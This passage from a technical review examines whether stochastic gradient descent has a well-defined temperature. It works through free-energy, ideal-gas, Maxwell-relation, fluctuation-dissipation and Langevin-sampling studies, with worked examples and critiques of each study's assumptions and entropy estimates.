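For each learning rate, Sadrtdinov and colleagues choose T = dU/dS so that the minimum of U − TS falls at that learning rate. The minimum itself is therefore no evidence that SGD minimizes free energy. The test is whether such a T exists over a broad range of learning rates and rises with the learning rate.

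These two requirements reduce to one. In a plot of loss against entropy, T is the slope of a straight line that touches the curve at the chosen point and lies on or below it everywhere else. Suppose three learning rates give entropies of 0, 1 and 2. If the losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, any T between 0.1 and 0.2 puts the minimum free energy at the middle learning rate. If the losses are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, no T works, because the middle learning rate would need a T of at least 0.2 to beat the lowest and at most 0.1 to beat the highest. A suitable T exists at every point only if the curve is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as entropy grows. Since entropy rises with the learning rate in these runs, if a suitable T exists at every point, it cannot fall as the learning rate rises.

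The 8-channel network passed this test for learning rates from 0.00018 to 0.01. At much higher rates, the loss and the entropy approached their values for weights spread evenly over the sphere, as they would in a Gibbs distribution at infinite temperature. The 64-channel network passed for learning rates from 0.001 to 0.0052. Its temperatures fitted a power law with a similar exponent but were much lower. The results were similar for ResNet-18 and for CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, so all eight combinations of architecture, width and data set passed. The highest learning rate in each tested range was 5 to 56 times the lowest.

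Some choices in the analysis made the test easier to pass. Sadrtdinov and colleagues smoothed both curves. They left out the lowest learning rates because those runs had not settled or were still converging, and the highest because those runs were close to a random walk. They also accepted a range of temperatures for each learning rate, counting any that brought the free energy within a set tolerance of its minimum. The tolerance ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the network.

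Passing even a strict version of the test would not establish a Gibbs distribution. The earlier bowl with uneven noise passes, although the heat capacity and susceptibility formulas give wrong answers for it. Its two halves fluctuate as if at different temperatures, whose average is T̄. When all the noise is scaled up or down together, the average loss is 5T̄ and the entropy is 5 log T̄ plus a constant. The loss therefore grows exponentially with entropy, so the curve is convex and dU/dS equals T̄ at every noise level. More generally, any process passes if its loss and the distances between its weight vectors both grow as powers of the learning rate, because entropy depends on the logarithm of distance. A process would fail if its loss leveled off while its weights continued to spread.

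A stronger test would compare dU/dS with a temperature measured independently. On the unit sphere, isotropic gradient noise of variance σ² gives T = ησ²/2, and an experimenter can measure σ² from the spread of the batch gradients. Sadrtdinov and colleagues do not report this comparison. They cite the formula only as motivation, because they do not expect real noise to be isotropic.

### Large networks at low learning rates

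Below a learning rate of 0.001, the 64-channel network did not reach a stationary state. Its loss and entropy kept falling, so the procedure for finding T did not apply. Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead divided the change in loss by the change in entropy between nearby points of the same run. This ratio fell steadily toward zero at every low learning rate. They suggest that the temperature undergoes a sharp phase transition to zero, and compare this transition to the loss of electrical resistance in a superconductor.

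Their explanation is that in a network too small to fit every example, the gradients from individual examples cancel only on average at the minimum, so SGD remains noisy there. In a network that fits every example, each of these gradients is zero at the minimum, and the noise vanishes. They illustrate this with a toy problem on a sphere in three-dimensional space. Each training example is a great circle, and its loss is the squared distance to the plane of that circle. Two great circles always cross, so SGD with two examples can reach zero loss, and it converged to a crossing point. Three great circles usually have no point in common, and with three examples SGD kept fluctuating around a compromise between them.

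An example with a single weight w shows why the change can be sharp. Suppose the curvature is 4 and the noise variance is 400w² rather than constant. Each step then multiplies the variance of the weight by (1 − 4η)² + 400η². When the learning rate η is below about 0.019, this factor is less than 1 and the weight converges to zero. Above that rate, the weight's spread grows until the loss is no longer quadratic. Noise that vanishes at the minimum is therefore enough to explain a threshold in the learning rate, without thermodynamics.

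The evidence from the ConvNet only partly fits this explanation. If the noise vanishes at the minimum, the typical gradient of a batch should eventually shrink in proportion to the gradient over all the data. With 50,000 examples, it shrank only as the 0.78 power of that gradient. The exponent moved toward 1 when Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained on smaller subsets, which are easier to fit. On the full data set, the runs needed to tell whether the noise vanishes or levels off would be impractically long, as they acknowledge, so a temperature of exactly zero is an extrapolation.

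The ratio dU/dS used for these runs also differs from the temperature of a stationary state. Suppose that training converges and all distances between successive weight vectors shrink by the same factor. Halving the distances then quarters the loss, so dU/dS = 2U/d. This falls to zero along with the loss, even in gradient descent without noise. A falling ratio therefore confirms that the run is converging but does not measure how strongly noise shakes the weights. The measurement can also be unreliable, since the unsmoothed ratio was often negative for the large ConvNet on CIFAR-100.

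In the ideal-gas study, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found a similar result for training with weight decay. They widened a ResNet-18 until it could fit all of CIFAR-10. The loss and the gradient noise stabilized at the three highest effective learning rates, but at lower rates both were still declining after 10,000 steps. A network that can fit its data therefore doesn't have a defined long-run temperature at every learning rate.

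### Weight decay as pressure

Ordinary training lets the length of the weight vector change. When the output depends only on the direction of the weights, every batch gradient is at right angles to the weight vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem every gradient step lengthens it. Let σ² be the noise variance in each direction when the length is 1. On average, the noise in one step adds η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r², and weight decay of strength λ removes 2ηλr². The two balance when

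r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ).

The temperature follows from the effective learning rate. It is

T = ησ²/(2r²) = √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))).

With p = λ, V = r²/2 and R = (d − 1)/2, the ideal gas law pV = RT becomes λr²/2 = (d − 1)ησ²/(4r²), which is the balance equation rearranged, so any network that satisfies the balance equation also satisfies the gas law. Sadrtdinov and colleagues recognize this and describe the radius test mainly as a sanity check, because the prediction needs only the stochastic equation.

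They chose V to make a second potential work. At constant temperature and pressure, a physical system minimizes the Gibbs energy, G = U − TS + pV, instead of the free energy U − TS. The entropy of weights on a sphere of radius r is

S = S_unit + (d − 1) log r,

where S_unit is the entropy of the directions alone. The part of G that depends on the radius is therefore pV − T(d − 1) log r. Sadrtdinov and colleagues looked for a V that makes this lowest at the radius where noise and weight decay balance, and V = r²/2 does so. As with T in the free-energy study, part of the minimum is there by construction. In the definition's favor, the same V works whether the experimenter holds the learning rate or the effective learning rate fixed. It is not a volume in the geometric sense, since the surface of the sphere grows as r to the power d − 1.

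### Four tests, two of them only in simulation

Sadrtdinov and colleagues derive four predictions from the gas picture:

- The radius settles at the value given by the balance equation.
- For each pair of η and λ, the measured G is lower at that pair's own stationary state than at the stationary states of other pairs.
- Entropy changes with η and λ according to a Maxwell relation, which ties changes in entropy to changes in volume.
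- Entropy stays constant along an adiabatic path, on which no heat flows. In an ideal gas, such a path keeps pV^γ constant, where γ is the ratio of the heat capacity at constant pressure to the heat capacity at constant volume.

They first checked all four in a simulation with three weights. The loss is one plus the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and a fixed direction, and the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction along the sphere. The measured U and S matched the exact formulas from theory. Near its minimum, this loss is a bowl with two directions, so the average loss is T and the heat capacity at constant volume is 1. This is half the number of directions, the same rule as for the ten-direction bowl. The heat capacity at constant pressure is larger by R, which is also 1 here, so γ = 2. Since pV² is proportional to η, changing only the weight decay should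 leave the entropy unchanged, and it did. The measured G was lowest at the predicted pair of settings or very close to it.

The temperature in this simulation comes from the known noise rather than from a search for a minimum, so this is a more demanding test of G than the one in the free-energy study. Because the simulated noise satisfies the derivation's assumptions by design, the agreement confirms the algebra, the entropy estimator in three dimensions and the use of a continuous equation for small steps, but it is not evidence about the noise in a real network.

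In a real network the noise is uneven, so the energy is an implicit potential of the kind Chaudhari and Soatto describe, and nobody has a formula for it. Without the energy, an experimenter cannot compute G or the heat capacities needed for an adiabatic path, and can test only the radius and the Maxwell relation.

The main network for these two tests was a ResNet-18 with 43,692 trainable weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of η and λ. Sadrtdinov and colleagues made it much narrower than usual so that they could hold 1,000 copies of the weights in memory and so that the network could not fit every training example. The radius matched the prediction closely except at large η and λ. In that range the average gradient, which the continuous equation omits, also lengthens the weight vector, and correcting for this brought the prediction closer to the measurements.

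The predicted radius uses the noise variance σ² measured in each run because σ² varied between runs, mainly with the product ηλ. With λ at 0.1, the temperature computed from the measured σ² fell as the learning rate rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, and then rose again. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suspect that the runs with the largest ηλ settle in different regions of the landscape. The gas law still holds in each run, because noise and weight decay balance at whatever noise level the run produces, but it no longer predicts the radius from η and λ alone. The researchers propose an analogy with a real gas, for which physicists multiply RT by a factor that varies with temperature and pressure.

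This temperature is also measured differently from the one in the free-energy study. It comes from the size of the gradient noise, while the other is the slope of loss against entropy. The two would have to agree for a Gibbs distribution with the training loss as energy. Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured the loss, the entropy and the noise together in runs on a fixed sphere, so they had the data to compare the two temperatures, but they do not report a comparison. A mismatch would show how far the implicit potential is from the loss.

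### How much the Maxwell relation adds

Physicists use Maxwell relations to infer changes in entropy, which are hard to measure, from changes in quantities such as volume. The relations follow from the fact that the order of differentiation does not affect the second derivatives of a potential. Applied to G for training at a fixed learning rate, this gives

∂S/∂(log η) − ∂S/∂(log λ) = (d − 1)/2,

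where each derivative holds the other setting constant. At a fixed effective learning rate, the relation is simpler: ∂S/∂(log λ) = −(d − 1)/2. To test both, Sadrtdinov and colleagues fitted a smooth quadratic surface to the noisy entropy estimates and compared its slopes with the predicted values. The largest relative errors over each range of settings were as follows.

| Network and data | Trainable weights | Fixed learning rate | Fixed effective learning rate |
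|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 43,692 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 43,692 | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 24,408 | 17.6% | 6.5% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-100 | 97,200 | 23.3% | 4.0% |

Most of the agreement comes from the radius, so an error of 3% is less impressive than it looks for an entropy in so many dimensions. The nearest-neighbor estimate gives only S_unit, to which Sadrtdinov and colleagues add (d − 1) log r, using the measured average length for r. The balance equation gives log r = ¼ log(η/λ) + ¼ log σ² + constant. The derivative of ¼ log(η/λ) is ¼ with respect to log η and −¼ with respect to log λ. The difference between them is ½, which multiplied by d − 1 gives the entire right-hand side.

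The remaining terms must therefore cancel. A quantity that depends only on the product ηλ has the same derivative with respect to log η as with respect to log λ, so σ² cancels to the extent that it depends only on ηλ. The Maxwell relation then holds if and only if S_unit also depends only on ηλ. This condition does not involve the energy or the heat capacity.

Earlier theoretical work, cited by Sadrtdinov and colleagues, had found that the stationary distribution of fully scale-invariant networks depends on ηλ. A scaling argument shows why. Take a run of such a network and multiply its starting weights by 2, its learning rate η by 4 and its weight decay λ by ¼. If the batches are the same, every later weight vector is twice as long as in the original run and points in the same direction. These changes leave ηλ the same and multiply η/λ by 16, whose fourth root is 2. Once the starting length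 no longer affects the run, the distribution of directions can therefore depend only on ηλ, and at a fixed ηλ the radius is proportional to the fourth root of η/λ.

This argument doesn't require isotropic or Gaussian noise, small steps or a Gibbs distribution, and it still holds if the weights circulate forever. With exact entropies and fully stationary runs, these networks would have to satisfy the Maxwell relation. The errors in the table therefore come from the entropy estimates, the smooth fit and incomplete stationarity. For the two ConvNets at a fixed learning rate, the errors averaged 6.1% and 12.3% and were largest at the edges of the range. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute part of the error to gradient noise that varies with the weights, but by the scaling argument, such variation does not break the relation in a fully scale-invariant network.

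They also trained a more conventional ResNet-18 on randomly cropped images. Of its 176,152 weights, 1,600 were not scale-invariant. Here the scaling argument is only approximate, so the Maxwell relation could fail. The measured radius was consistently larger than predicted, and σ² no longer depended on ηλ alone, but the largest error in the Maxwell relation was 8.6%. This is evidence that a small share of weights that are not scale-invariant barely disturbs the scaling, but it does not test whether the distribution is Gibbs.

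### Estimating entropy in 43,692 dimensions

The bias of a nearest-neighbor entropy estimate shrinks as N^(−2/d), where N is the number of samples and d is their dimension. For N = 1,000 and d = 43,692, this factor is 0.9997, so a thousand samples barely reduce the bias. Reducing the factor to one half would take more than 10^6,500 samples, so no feasible experiment can come close to the limit in which the estimator is correct.

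Both studies therefore rely on differences between entropies. If every entropy estimate is wrong by the same amount, the error affects neither the temperature dU/dS nor the Maxwell relation. In the ideal-gas study, Sadrtdinov and colleagues assume that the bias is roughly the same for all their stationary distributions and cite the accuracy of the Maxwell relation in support. In the free-energy study, they list possible bias in the entropy as a limitation.

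The assumption is reasonable if a higher learning rate widens the distribution without changing its shape. In high dimensions, though, the distance between two samples depends mostly on the directions with the largest spread, while the true entropy rises equally when the variance doubles in any direction. For example, with 10,000 independent Gaussian directions, half with variance 1 and half with variance 0.01, doubling the smaller variances raises the true entropy by about 1,730 but a distance-based estimate by only about 50. Doubling the larger variances instead raises the true entropy by the same amount but the estimate by about 3,440. Gradient noise in real networks is very uneven across directions, so such errors are plausible whenever the learning rate changes the shape of the distribution.

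The Maxwell relation cannot rule out biases in the entropy estimates that come from the shape of the distribution of directions. In a fully scale-invariant network, that shape depends only on ηλ, so these biases do too, and anything that depends only on ηλ cancels from the relation. The estimates could therefore get the dependence of entropy on temperature badly wrong and still satisfy the relation.

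Saving snapshots too close together can cause another error. In the ResNet-18 runs, Sadrtdinov and colleagues saved the weights every 25 steps. When noise and weight decay balance, each step turns the weight vector by an angle of √(2ηλ), which is 0.8 degrees at ηλ = 0.0001. If the turns are independent, they add up to about 4 degrees over 25 steps and more over longer gaps. A snapshot's nearest neighbor is then usually the one just before or after it, so the estimator measures how far the weights move in 25 steps rather than their spread over the whole run. This distance, too, depends only on ηλ, so the Maxwell relation would again hold.

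The temperature dU/dS is more sensitive to this error. In a quadratic bowl with constant noise, the spread of the weights grows as the square root of the learning rate, while the distance covered in a fixed small number of steps grows in proportion to it. An estimator that measured the short-term distance would therefore give an entropy that rises twice as fast as it should and a T that is half its true value. T would still increase smoothly with the learning rate, so the test in the free-energy study would not detect the error, but recomputing the entropy from snapshots spaced further apart would.

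## Tests that compare fluctuations with responses

The studies of long runs estimated temperature from dU/dS or from the size of the gradient noise, without disturbing the network. A Gibbs distribution also predicts how far a force moves the weights. Physicists use this prediction to test whether glasses and other systems that may be out of equilibrium have a temperature.

### Plotting response against correlation

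The experimenter waits for a stationary state and then makes two records. The first is the correlation C(t), the average product of a weight's deviation from its mean at one moment and its deviation a time t later. At t = 0 this is the variance. The second is the response χ(t), the shift in the average weight per unit of push after a constant push has acted for a time t. At equilibrium,

χ(t) = (C(0) − C(t))/T.

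After a long time C(t) is zero, and the formula becomes the earlier one, χ = Var(w)/T.

In the direction of curvature 4 at T = 0.02, the correlation decays from 0.005 as exp(−4t), with time measured so that one step lasts η, and the response rises toward 0.25 at the same rate. Plotting the response against the correlation, with one point for each t, gives a straight line of slope −1/T = −50. Dividing the variance by the final response also gives a value of T, but it does so whether or not that value is right. The plot gives a value at every t, and the test passes only if these values agree.

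Noise that grows with curvature can bend the line. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 10, the flat direction had a temperature of 0.005 and the steep one 0.05. If the experimenter sums the correlations and the responses over both directions, the slope at short times corresponds to the average temperature, 0.0275. The steep direction settles first, so at long times only the flat one is still changing, and the slope corresponds to its temperature, 0.005.

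A straight line can also mislead, as two of the cases below show.

| Noise | All weights added together | Each weight separately | Push one weight, observe another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in every direction | straight, T = 0.02 | 0.02 for each | formula holds |
| Equal curvatures, half the directions at 0.01 and half at 0.03 | straight, T = 0.02 | 0.01 or 0.03 | formula holds |
| Curvatures 1 and 10, noise proportional to curvature | bent, from 0.0275 to 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.05 | formula holds |
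| The same noise, rotated by 45 degrees | straight, T = 0.0275 | 0.0275 for both | formula fails |

In the last row the weights circulate around the minimum, so the state is not an equilibrium. Pushing one weight does not change the average of the other. But the two weights fluctuate together, with a covariance of about 0.004, and the formula predicts a response of 0.15 from that covariance. A straight line therefore gives a temperature only for the plotted quantity. A temperature for the whole network requires the same slope for other quantities and for pairs of them.

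### A relation that needs only a plateau

Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-Dissipation Relations for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a relation that an experimenter can check without pushing anything. Let g be the gradient on the current batch, including any weight decay. One step replaces w by w − ηg, so the squared length of the weight vector becomes

|w|² − 2η w·g + η²|g|².

In a stationary state the average squared length is the same before and after the step, so the last two terms cancel on average. If SGD draws each batch independently of the current weights, the average of g over batches is the full gradient ∇L, which leaves

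⟨w·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨|g|²⟩.

This holds for any noise distribution, any loss and large steps. For example, with a curvature of 100, η = 0.01 and σ² = 4, finite steps double the variance of the weight to 0.0004, so the left side is 100 × 0.0004 = 0.04. On the right side, the slope and the noise each contribute 4 to the average squared gradient, which gives 0.005 × 8 = 0.04.

Near a quadratic minimum, the left side is twice the average excess loss, so the average excess loss equals (η/4)⟨|g|²⟩. Yaida concludes that the learning rate times the total squared gradient plays the role of temperature. This is a reasonable intuition, but the relation cannot confirm it, because all four states in the table are stationary and therefore satisfy the relation, including the one with circulating weights.

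Within a single run of SGD without momentum, the relation follows almost directly from the update rule. Over any n steps, the averages of w·g and (η/2)|g|² differ by exactly the net change in |w|² divided by 2ηn, so they must approach each other as n grows if the weights stay bounded. The check can therefore detect only a weight vector that is still growing or shrinking, and it can miss even that if the length rises and then returns to its starting value. Yaida cautions that the relation is necessary for stationarity but not sufficient.

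The ideal gas law comes from a special case in which noise balances weight decay and only weight decay contributes to the left side.

Yaida tested the relation on a network with two hidden layers, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, and on a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum. Both used batches of 100 and weight decay. Without weight decay, the weights of such classifiers can grow forever and never reach a stationary state. At each point in training, he averaged both sides of the relation over the second half of the run up to then. The two averages converged during 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, and again after he lowered the rate, though more slowly at lower rates.

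He then used the relation to set the learning rate automatically. At the end of each epoch, his scheduler compares the two averages. If they agree to within 1%, it cuts the learning rate by 10% and starts new averages. By the identity above, agreement to within 1% means the net change in |w|² is under 1% of what the squared steps alone would have added. On both tasks, the final accuracy was comparable to that of a preset schedule that divided the rate by 10 every 100 epochs, and better than that of AMSGrad, an optimizer that adapts its own step sizes. This shows that the relation is useful for detecting plateaus, a use that doesn't require a temperature.

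A second relation, which reveals more about the landscape, comes from applying the same argument to the loss instead of the squared length. If the curvature and the noise are constant, the average squared gradient over all the data should grow in proportion to the learning rate when the rate is small. It did so for the digit classifier up to a rate of about 0.01, but for the convolutional network Yaida found clear departures from a straight line even near 0.001. A quadratic bowl with constant noise and a temperature simply proportional to η are therefore both poor models of that network except at very low learning rates.

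The stationarity argument also works for the product of any two weights. On a quadratic loss, it gives Mandt and colleagues' equation for the weight covariance, but with the full squared gradient in place of the noise. Han, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Fluctuation-dissipation Type Theorem in Stochastic Linear Learning*, tested an equation of this form on a single weight matrix trained with squared error on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten letters. They estimated the weight fluctuations and the noise over tens of thousands of steps. The two sides of the equation had nearly the same pattern on all three datasets, but they left the overall constant free, so the comparison does not determine a temperature.

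Han and colleagues also looked for circulation, which appears as an antisymmetric part in the product of the curvature and the weight covariance. The largest element of this part was between 4.5% and 12% of the largest element of the noise matrix, compared with 67% in the rotated example above. They acknowledge that the measure is crude, but it suggests that linear networks on these data sets stay fairly close to equilibrium.

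They report that their formula does not match Yaida's and suspect that several such theorems exist. The mismatch seems more likely to arise simply because his relation includes the noise of the whole gradient, while their noise matrix includes the batch-to-batch variation in the correlation between inputs and outputs but omits the variation in the inputs' correlations with one another.

### Ordinary and persistent SGD

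In *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Mignacco and Urbani (2021) calculated the full plot of response against correlation. In their model, a single layer of N weights learns to separate two Gaussian clouds of points in N dimensions. An example's loss is zero if the network classifies it correctly by at least a set margin, and otherwise grows quadratically with the shortfall. At each step, every example enters the batch with probability b.

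Dynamical mean-field theory gives the response directly, so there was no need to perturb simulated networks. The theory applies when the number of weights and the number of examples both grow without limit at a fixed ratio. In this limit, all the other weights act on any one weight through a random force and a memory of its own past. The correlation and response functions determine the statistics of that force and memory, which in turn determine the two functions, so the calculation is repeated until they are consistent. Temperature is not an input, so the plot did not have to be a straight line.

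For ordinary SGD, the plot was a straight line. With six examples per weight, b = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, its slope gave T = 0.015. The temperature rose with the learning rate and approached zero as the learning rate did. This is better evidence for a single temperature than a smooth dU/dS, because it compares a response with a fluctuation at many time differences. But the plot sums over all the weights, so it does not rule out the second and fourth rows of the table. Mignacco and Urbani describe the stationary state as out of equilibrium.

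The temperature was highest at an intermediate batch fraction b and fell toward zero at both ends, which surprised them. The peak probably arises largely because their update sums the gradients of the examples in the batch. The variance of each example's contribution is then proportional to b(1 − b), which is zero at b = 0 and b = 1 and largest in between. Most training code averages over the batch instead, which makes the variance proportional to (1 − b)/b, and this falls steadily as the batch grows. The peak therefore does not contradict the usual rule that larger batches make training colder.

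In persistent SGD, examples stay in the batch for a while instead of being redrawn at every step. An example spends an average time τ outside the batch before returning. The plot is then curved at short times and straight at long times. A persistent force moves a weight smoothly, so C(0) − C(t) grows at first as t², while the response to a push grows as t. Their ratio, the apparent temperature, therefore starts at zero. Once the batch has turned over, the ratio levels off at a value that Mignacco and Urbani take as the effective temperature.

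This temperature rises with τ because, while a batch lasts, the weights settle into a minimum of the loss on those examples alone, and the examples that replace them then produce large gradients. The temperature was about 0.05 whether the initial weights had a variance of 1, 0.1 or 0.01, as we would expect of a stationary state around a unique minimum.

Task difficulty matters mostly because it affects whether the network can fit every example. A plane can separate the clouds if the number of examples per weight is below a critical value, which depends on how widely the clouds spread. With no weight decay, training then reaches zero loss and stops, and the temperature falls to zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggested the same for their wide ConvNet, but here no extrapolation is needed because the loss is exactly zero over a whole region of weights.

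Mignacco and Urbani compared noise levels in this regime by training two copies of the network from the same initial weights on different batches and measuring the distance between them at the end. The distance rose with τ and peaked at an intermediate b, as the temperature had on the harder task. When the distance was larger, fewer examples lay exactly on the margin, which they interpret as a more robust solution. The distance is a sensible measure of noise, but it is not a temperature because it involves no energy or response.

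All of this concerns one layer of weights and a landscape with no separate valleys. Mignacco and Urbani expect that in more complex networks the roughness of the landscape would add to the noise from the batches. One could test a deep network directly by training two copies on the same sequence of batches, pushing one slightly, and recording how far apart they drift on average.

### Past the interpolation threshold

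Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, apply the same theory to double descent. As a network grows, its error on new data often rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough weights to fit every training example, and then falls again. They study linear regression, in which a network with d weights learns from N examples whose labels come from a fixed set of true weights plus noise of variance D. The number of weights per example is a = d/N, so the threshold is at a = 1.

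Below the threshold and without weight decay, they find a long-run test error of D/(1 − a). They also express this error through a susceptibility, defined as the total shift in the weights under a constant push rather than as a rescaled variance. The susceptibility times the fraction of examples in each batch equals a/(1 − a), and the test error is D times one plus that product. At a = 0.5 the error is 2D, and at a = 0.9 it is 10D. The error and the susceptibility both diverge at the threshold because some directions become almost flat, so a push or a noisy label moves the weights a long way along them. Simulations closely matched the error formula.

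Li and Goldenfeld find that the fluctuation-dissipation relation holds exactly below the threshold, with temperature T = q/2, where q is the average squared difference between a starting weight and the corresponding true weight. This temperature is harder to accept, because the formula includes the starting weights but not the learning rate, the batch size or the label noise. Below the threshold the loss has a single minimum, so the weights should eventually stop depending on their starting values.

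Two steps of the calculation explain this. First, the theory lets the learning rate η go to zero. Yaida had already pointed out that this limit removes the batch noise, because each step multiplies the noise by η. Accordingly, Li and Goldenfeld find that without weight decay, sampling batches only slows training down. The remaining fluctuations come from differences in the starting weights. For a direction that relaxes at a rate k, their correlation between times t₁ and t₂ is q exp(−k(t₁ + t₂)), which decays to zero.

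Second, they assume that the correlation depends only on the time difference. The correlation then becomes q exp(−k|t₁ − t₂|)/2k, the same as for a weight that steady noise keeps at temperature q/2, and the relation holds for every k, whatever the data. So the value q/2 comes from the assumption and does not measure how much SGD fluctuates.

Above the threshold the relation fails, for a reason that does not depend on this assumption. With more weights than examples, a fraction (a − 1)/a of the directions in weight space has no effect on the training loss, so weights pushed along these directions do not return. The response to a brief push therefore levels off at (a − 1)/a instead of decaying to zero, and training never changes the components of the starting weights in these directions. Li and Goldenfeld call this broken ergodicity, meaning that the weights never explore the whole space, and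 compare it to a current that flows without resistance in a superconductor. The comparison is mathematically correct, but the same formula describes anything that moves without friction.

Their title says that the failure leads to generalization, which does not follow from their result. The test error above the threshold is

q(a − 1)/a + Da/(a − 1).

The first term is the memory of the starting weights, which increases the error. The second is the effect of the noisy labels, which shrinks as a grows, bringing the error down after the peak. For weights that start at zero, q is the mean square of the true weights. With q = 10 and D = 1, the error falls to about 6.3 at a = 1.46, and then stronger memory raises it to 10.1 at a = 10, compared with 11 for a network that always outputs zero.

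Li and Goldenfeld argue that confining the weights near their starting point limits how much noise they can fit. This is partly true, since weights that drifted along the flat directions would do worse than weights that stayed in place. But a small amount of weight decay pulls the weights back in every direction, so the response decays to zero and the memory disappears. The error still peaks near the threshold and falls beyond it, according to their formulas. Having more weights than examples causes both the failure of the relation and the second descent, and neither needs to cause the other.

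### Temperatures assigned from the settings

Many papers assign a temperature from the optimizer's settings, usually the learning rate divided by the batch size, η/S, instead of measuring one. In *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025) use this ratio as one axis of a phase diagram. The other axis comes from the variance of the initial weights, which they treat as the strength of disorder in a magnetic material. They treat the outputs of the last hidden layer as the material's spins.

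Park and colleagues study a network with two hidden layers of units that squash their inputs to between −1 and 1. They distinguish three phases by how the singular values of the weight matrices evolve (these measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs). In the ordered phase, the network learns well. If the initial weights are too large, the units saturate and the network jams. In the third phase, which they compare to a magnet too hot to stay magnetized, fluctuations prevent learning. They report that the phase boundaries they derive agree well with those in their simulations.

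The diagram is useful for choosing settings whether or not η/S is a temperature. The ratio comes from the size of the noise in one SGD step, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that a network in training is not at equilibrium. The ratio leaves out the variance of the gradients, which probably differs across the diagram. A saturated unit passes back almost no gradient, so the weights that feed it also receive little noise. At the same η/S, those weights are probably much colder in the jammed phase than in the ordered one.

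Assigned and measured temperatures agree up to a constant factor when steps are small, the state is stationary and noise is equal in every direction, as the basic derivation assumes. If the gradient of a single example has variance σ₁² in each direction, then T = ησ₁²/2S. With σ₁² = 400, η = 0.01 and S = 100, the ratio η/S is 0.0001 and the temperature is 0.02. This factor of 200 does not affect comparisons between runs as long as σ₁² is the same in all of them. In the ideal-gas runs, σ₁² varied.

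The temperature is also no longer proportional to η/S when the batch is a large part of the training set. As Yaida notes, the noise variance of a batch drawn without replacement is proportional to (1/S)(1 − S/N), where N is now the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples and batches of 500, the temperature is half what η/S implies. When the batch is the full training set, the temperature is zero, although η/S is still positive. In the model of Mignacco and Urbani, fitting every example also brings the temperature to zero at an unchanged η/S, while keeping examples in the batch for longer raises the temperature.

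## Sampling the loss landscape at a chosen temperature

Experimenters have to infer the temperature of SGD, and there may be no single temperature if the noise is uneven. They can instead choose a temperature T and sample weights from the Gibbs distribution at T. The formulas for heat capacity and susceptibility then hold by construction, as long as the sampling is adequate. However, the resulting values describe the loss landscape, and an optimizer may end up in a small and unusual part of it.

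### Thermal noise around a minimum

Langevin dynamics replaces the noise of random batches with artificial noise. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = −η∇L(w) + √(2ηT) ξ,

where ∇L comes from all the training data and ξ is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. This noise meets the conditions of the basic derivation, so for small η the weights settle into a Gibbs distribution at temperature T.

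In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise* (2023), Jules, Brener and colleagues used this method on a network of 883 weights. They assigned 300 random inputs to three classes at random, trained the network until its loss was almost zero, and then switched on the noise. The loss rose to a plateau whose height was proportional to T. The heat capacity calculated from the slope of the plateau loss against T agreed with the value calculated from the variance of the loss.

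They also looked at the whole distribution of the loss, which for a quadratic bowl with n directions is a gamma distribution with density proportional to L^(n/2 − 1) exp(−L/T). Fitting this form recovered the imposed temperature over several orders of magnitude. They knew T in advance, so this was a real test. The heat capacity, n/2, was between about 10 and 30. Jules and colleagues conclude that 20 to 60 directions constrain the network near the minimum, and that the loss is nearly flat along the others.

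Two other measurements ruled out a quadratic bowl. The curvatures grew in proportion to T, and the time for the loss's autocorrelation to fall by half decreased as 1/T, by about four orders of magnitude. In a quadratic bowl, both would be the same at every temperature.

### When a direction does not contribute one half

Equipartition gives each quadratic direction a heat capacity of ½. To see what other shapes give, take a loss k|w|^q in one direction, so that

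Z = ∫ exp(−k|w|^q/T) dw.

Substituting w = T^(1/q) x moves the temperature outside the integral, so Z is proportional to T^(1/q). The average loss is then U = T² d(log Z)/dT = T/q, and the heat capacity is 1/q. A quadratic direction therefore contributes ½ to the heat capacity, and a quartic one contributes ¼.

The total loss over n such directions still follows a gamma distribution, now with n/q in place of n/2. A heat capacity of 10 could therefore come from 20 quadratic directions or 40 quartic ones, since both produce the same distribution of the loss.

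The curvatures can distinguish between values of q, the power of distance with which the loss grows along a direction. At temperature T, the weight typically reaches a distance proportional to T^(1/q), where the curvature is proportional to T^(1 − 2/q). A quartic direction (q = 4) would give curvatures that grow as √T. Curvatures that grow in proportion to T correspond to a very large q, and each direction then contributes almost nothing to the heat capacity.

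An exponential wall is this extreme case, and Jules and colleagues propose it as the explanation. For a correctly classified example, the loss falls roughly exponentially as the decision boundary moves away. Their toy model has a single weight w with loss B exp(aw), and w cannot go below −w₀. When w₀ is large, the average loss is close to T/Λ, where Λ = aw₀ + log(T/B) − 0.577, and the heat capacity is 1/Λ − 1/Λ². With a = B = 1 and w₀ = 20, the heat capacity is 0.055 at T = 0.1 and 0.074 at T = 0.001. The toy model explains why the heat capacity hardly changed with temperature while the curvatures did.

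It also makes the count of directions unreliable. If each of the 300 examples had its own independent wall of this kind, their total heat capacity at T = 0.1 would be 16.5. The quadratic rule would convert that into 33 directions, well within the reported range, even though all 300 directions have walls.

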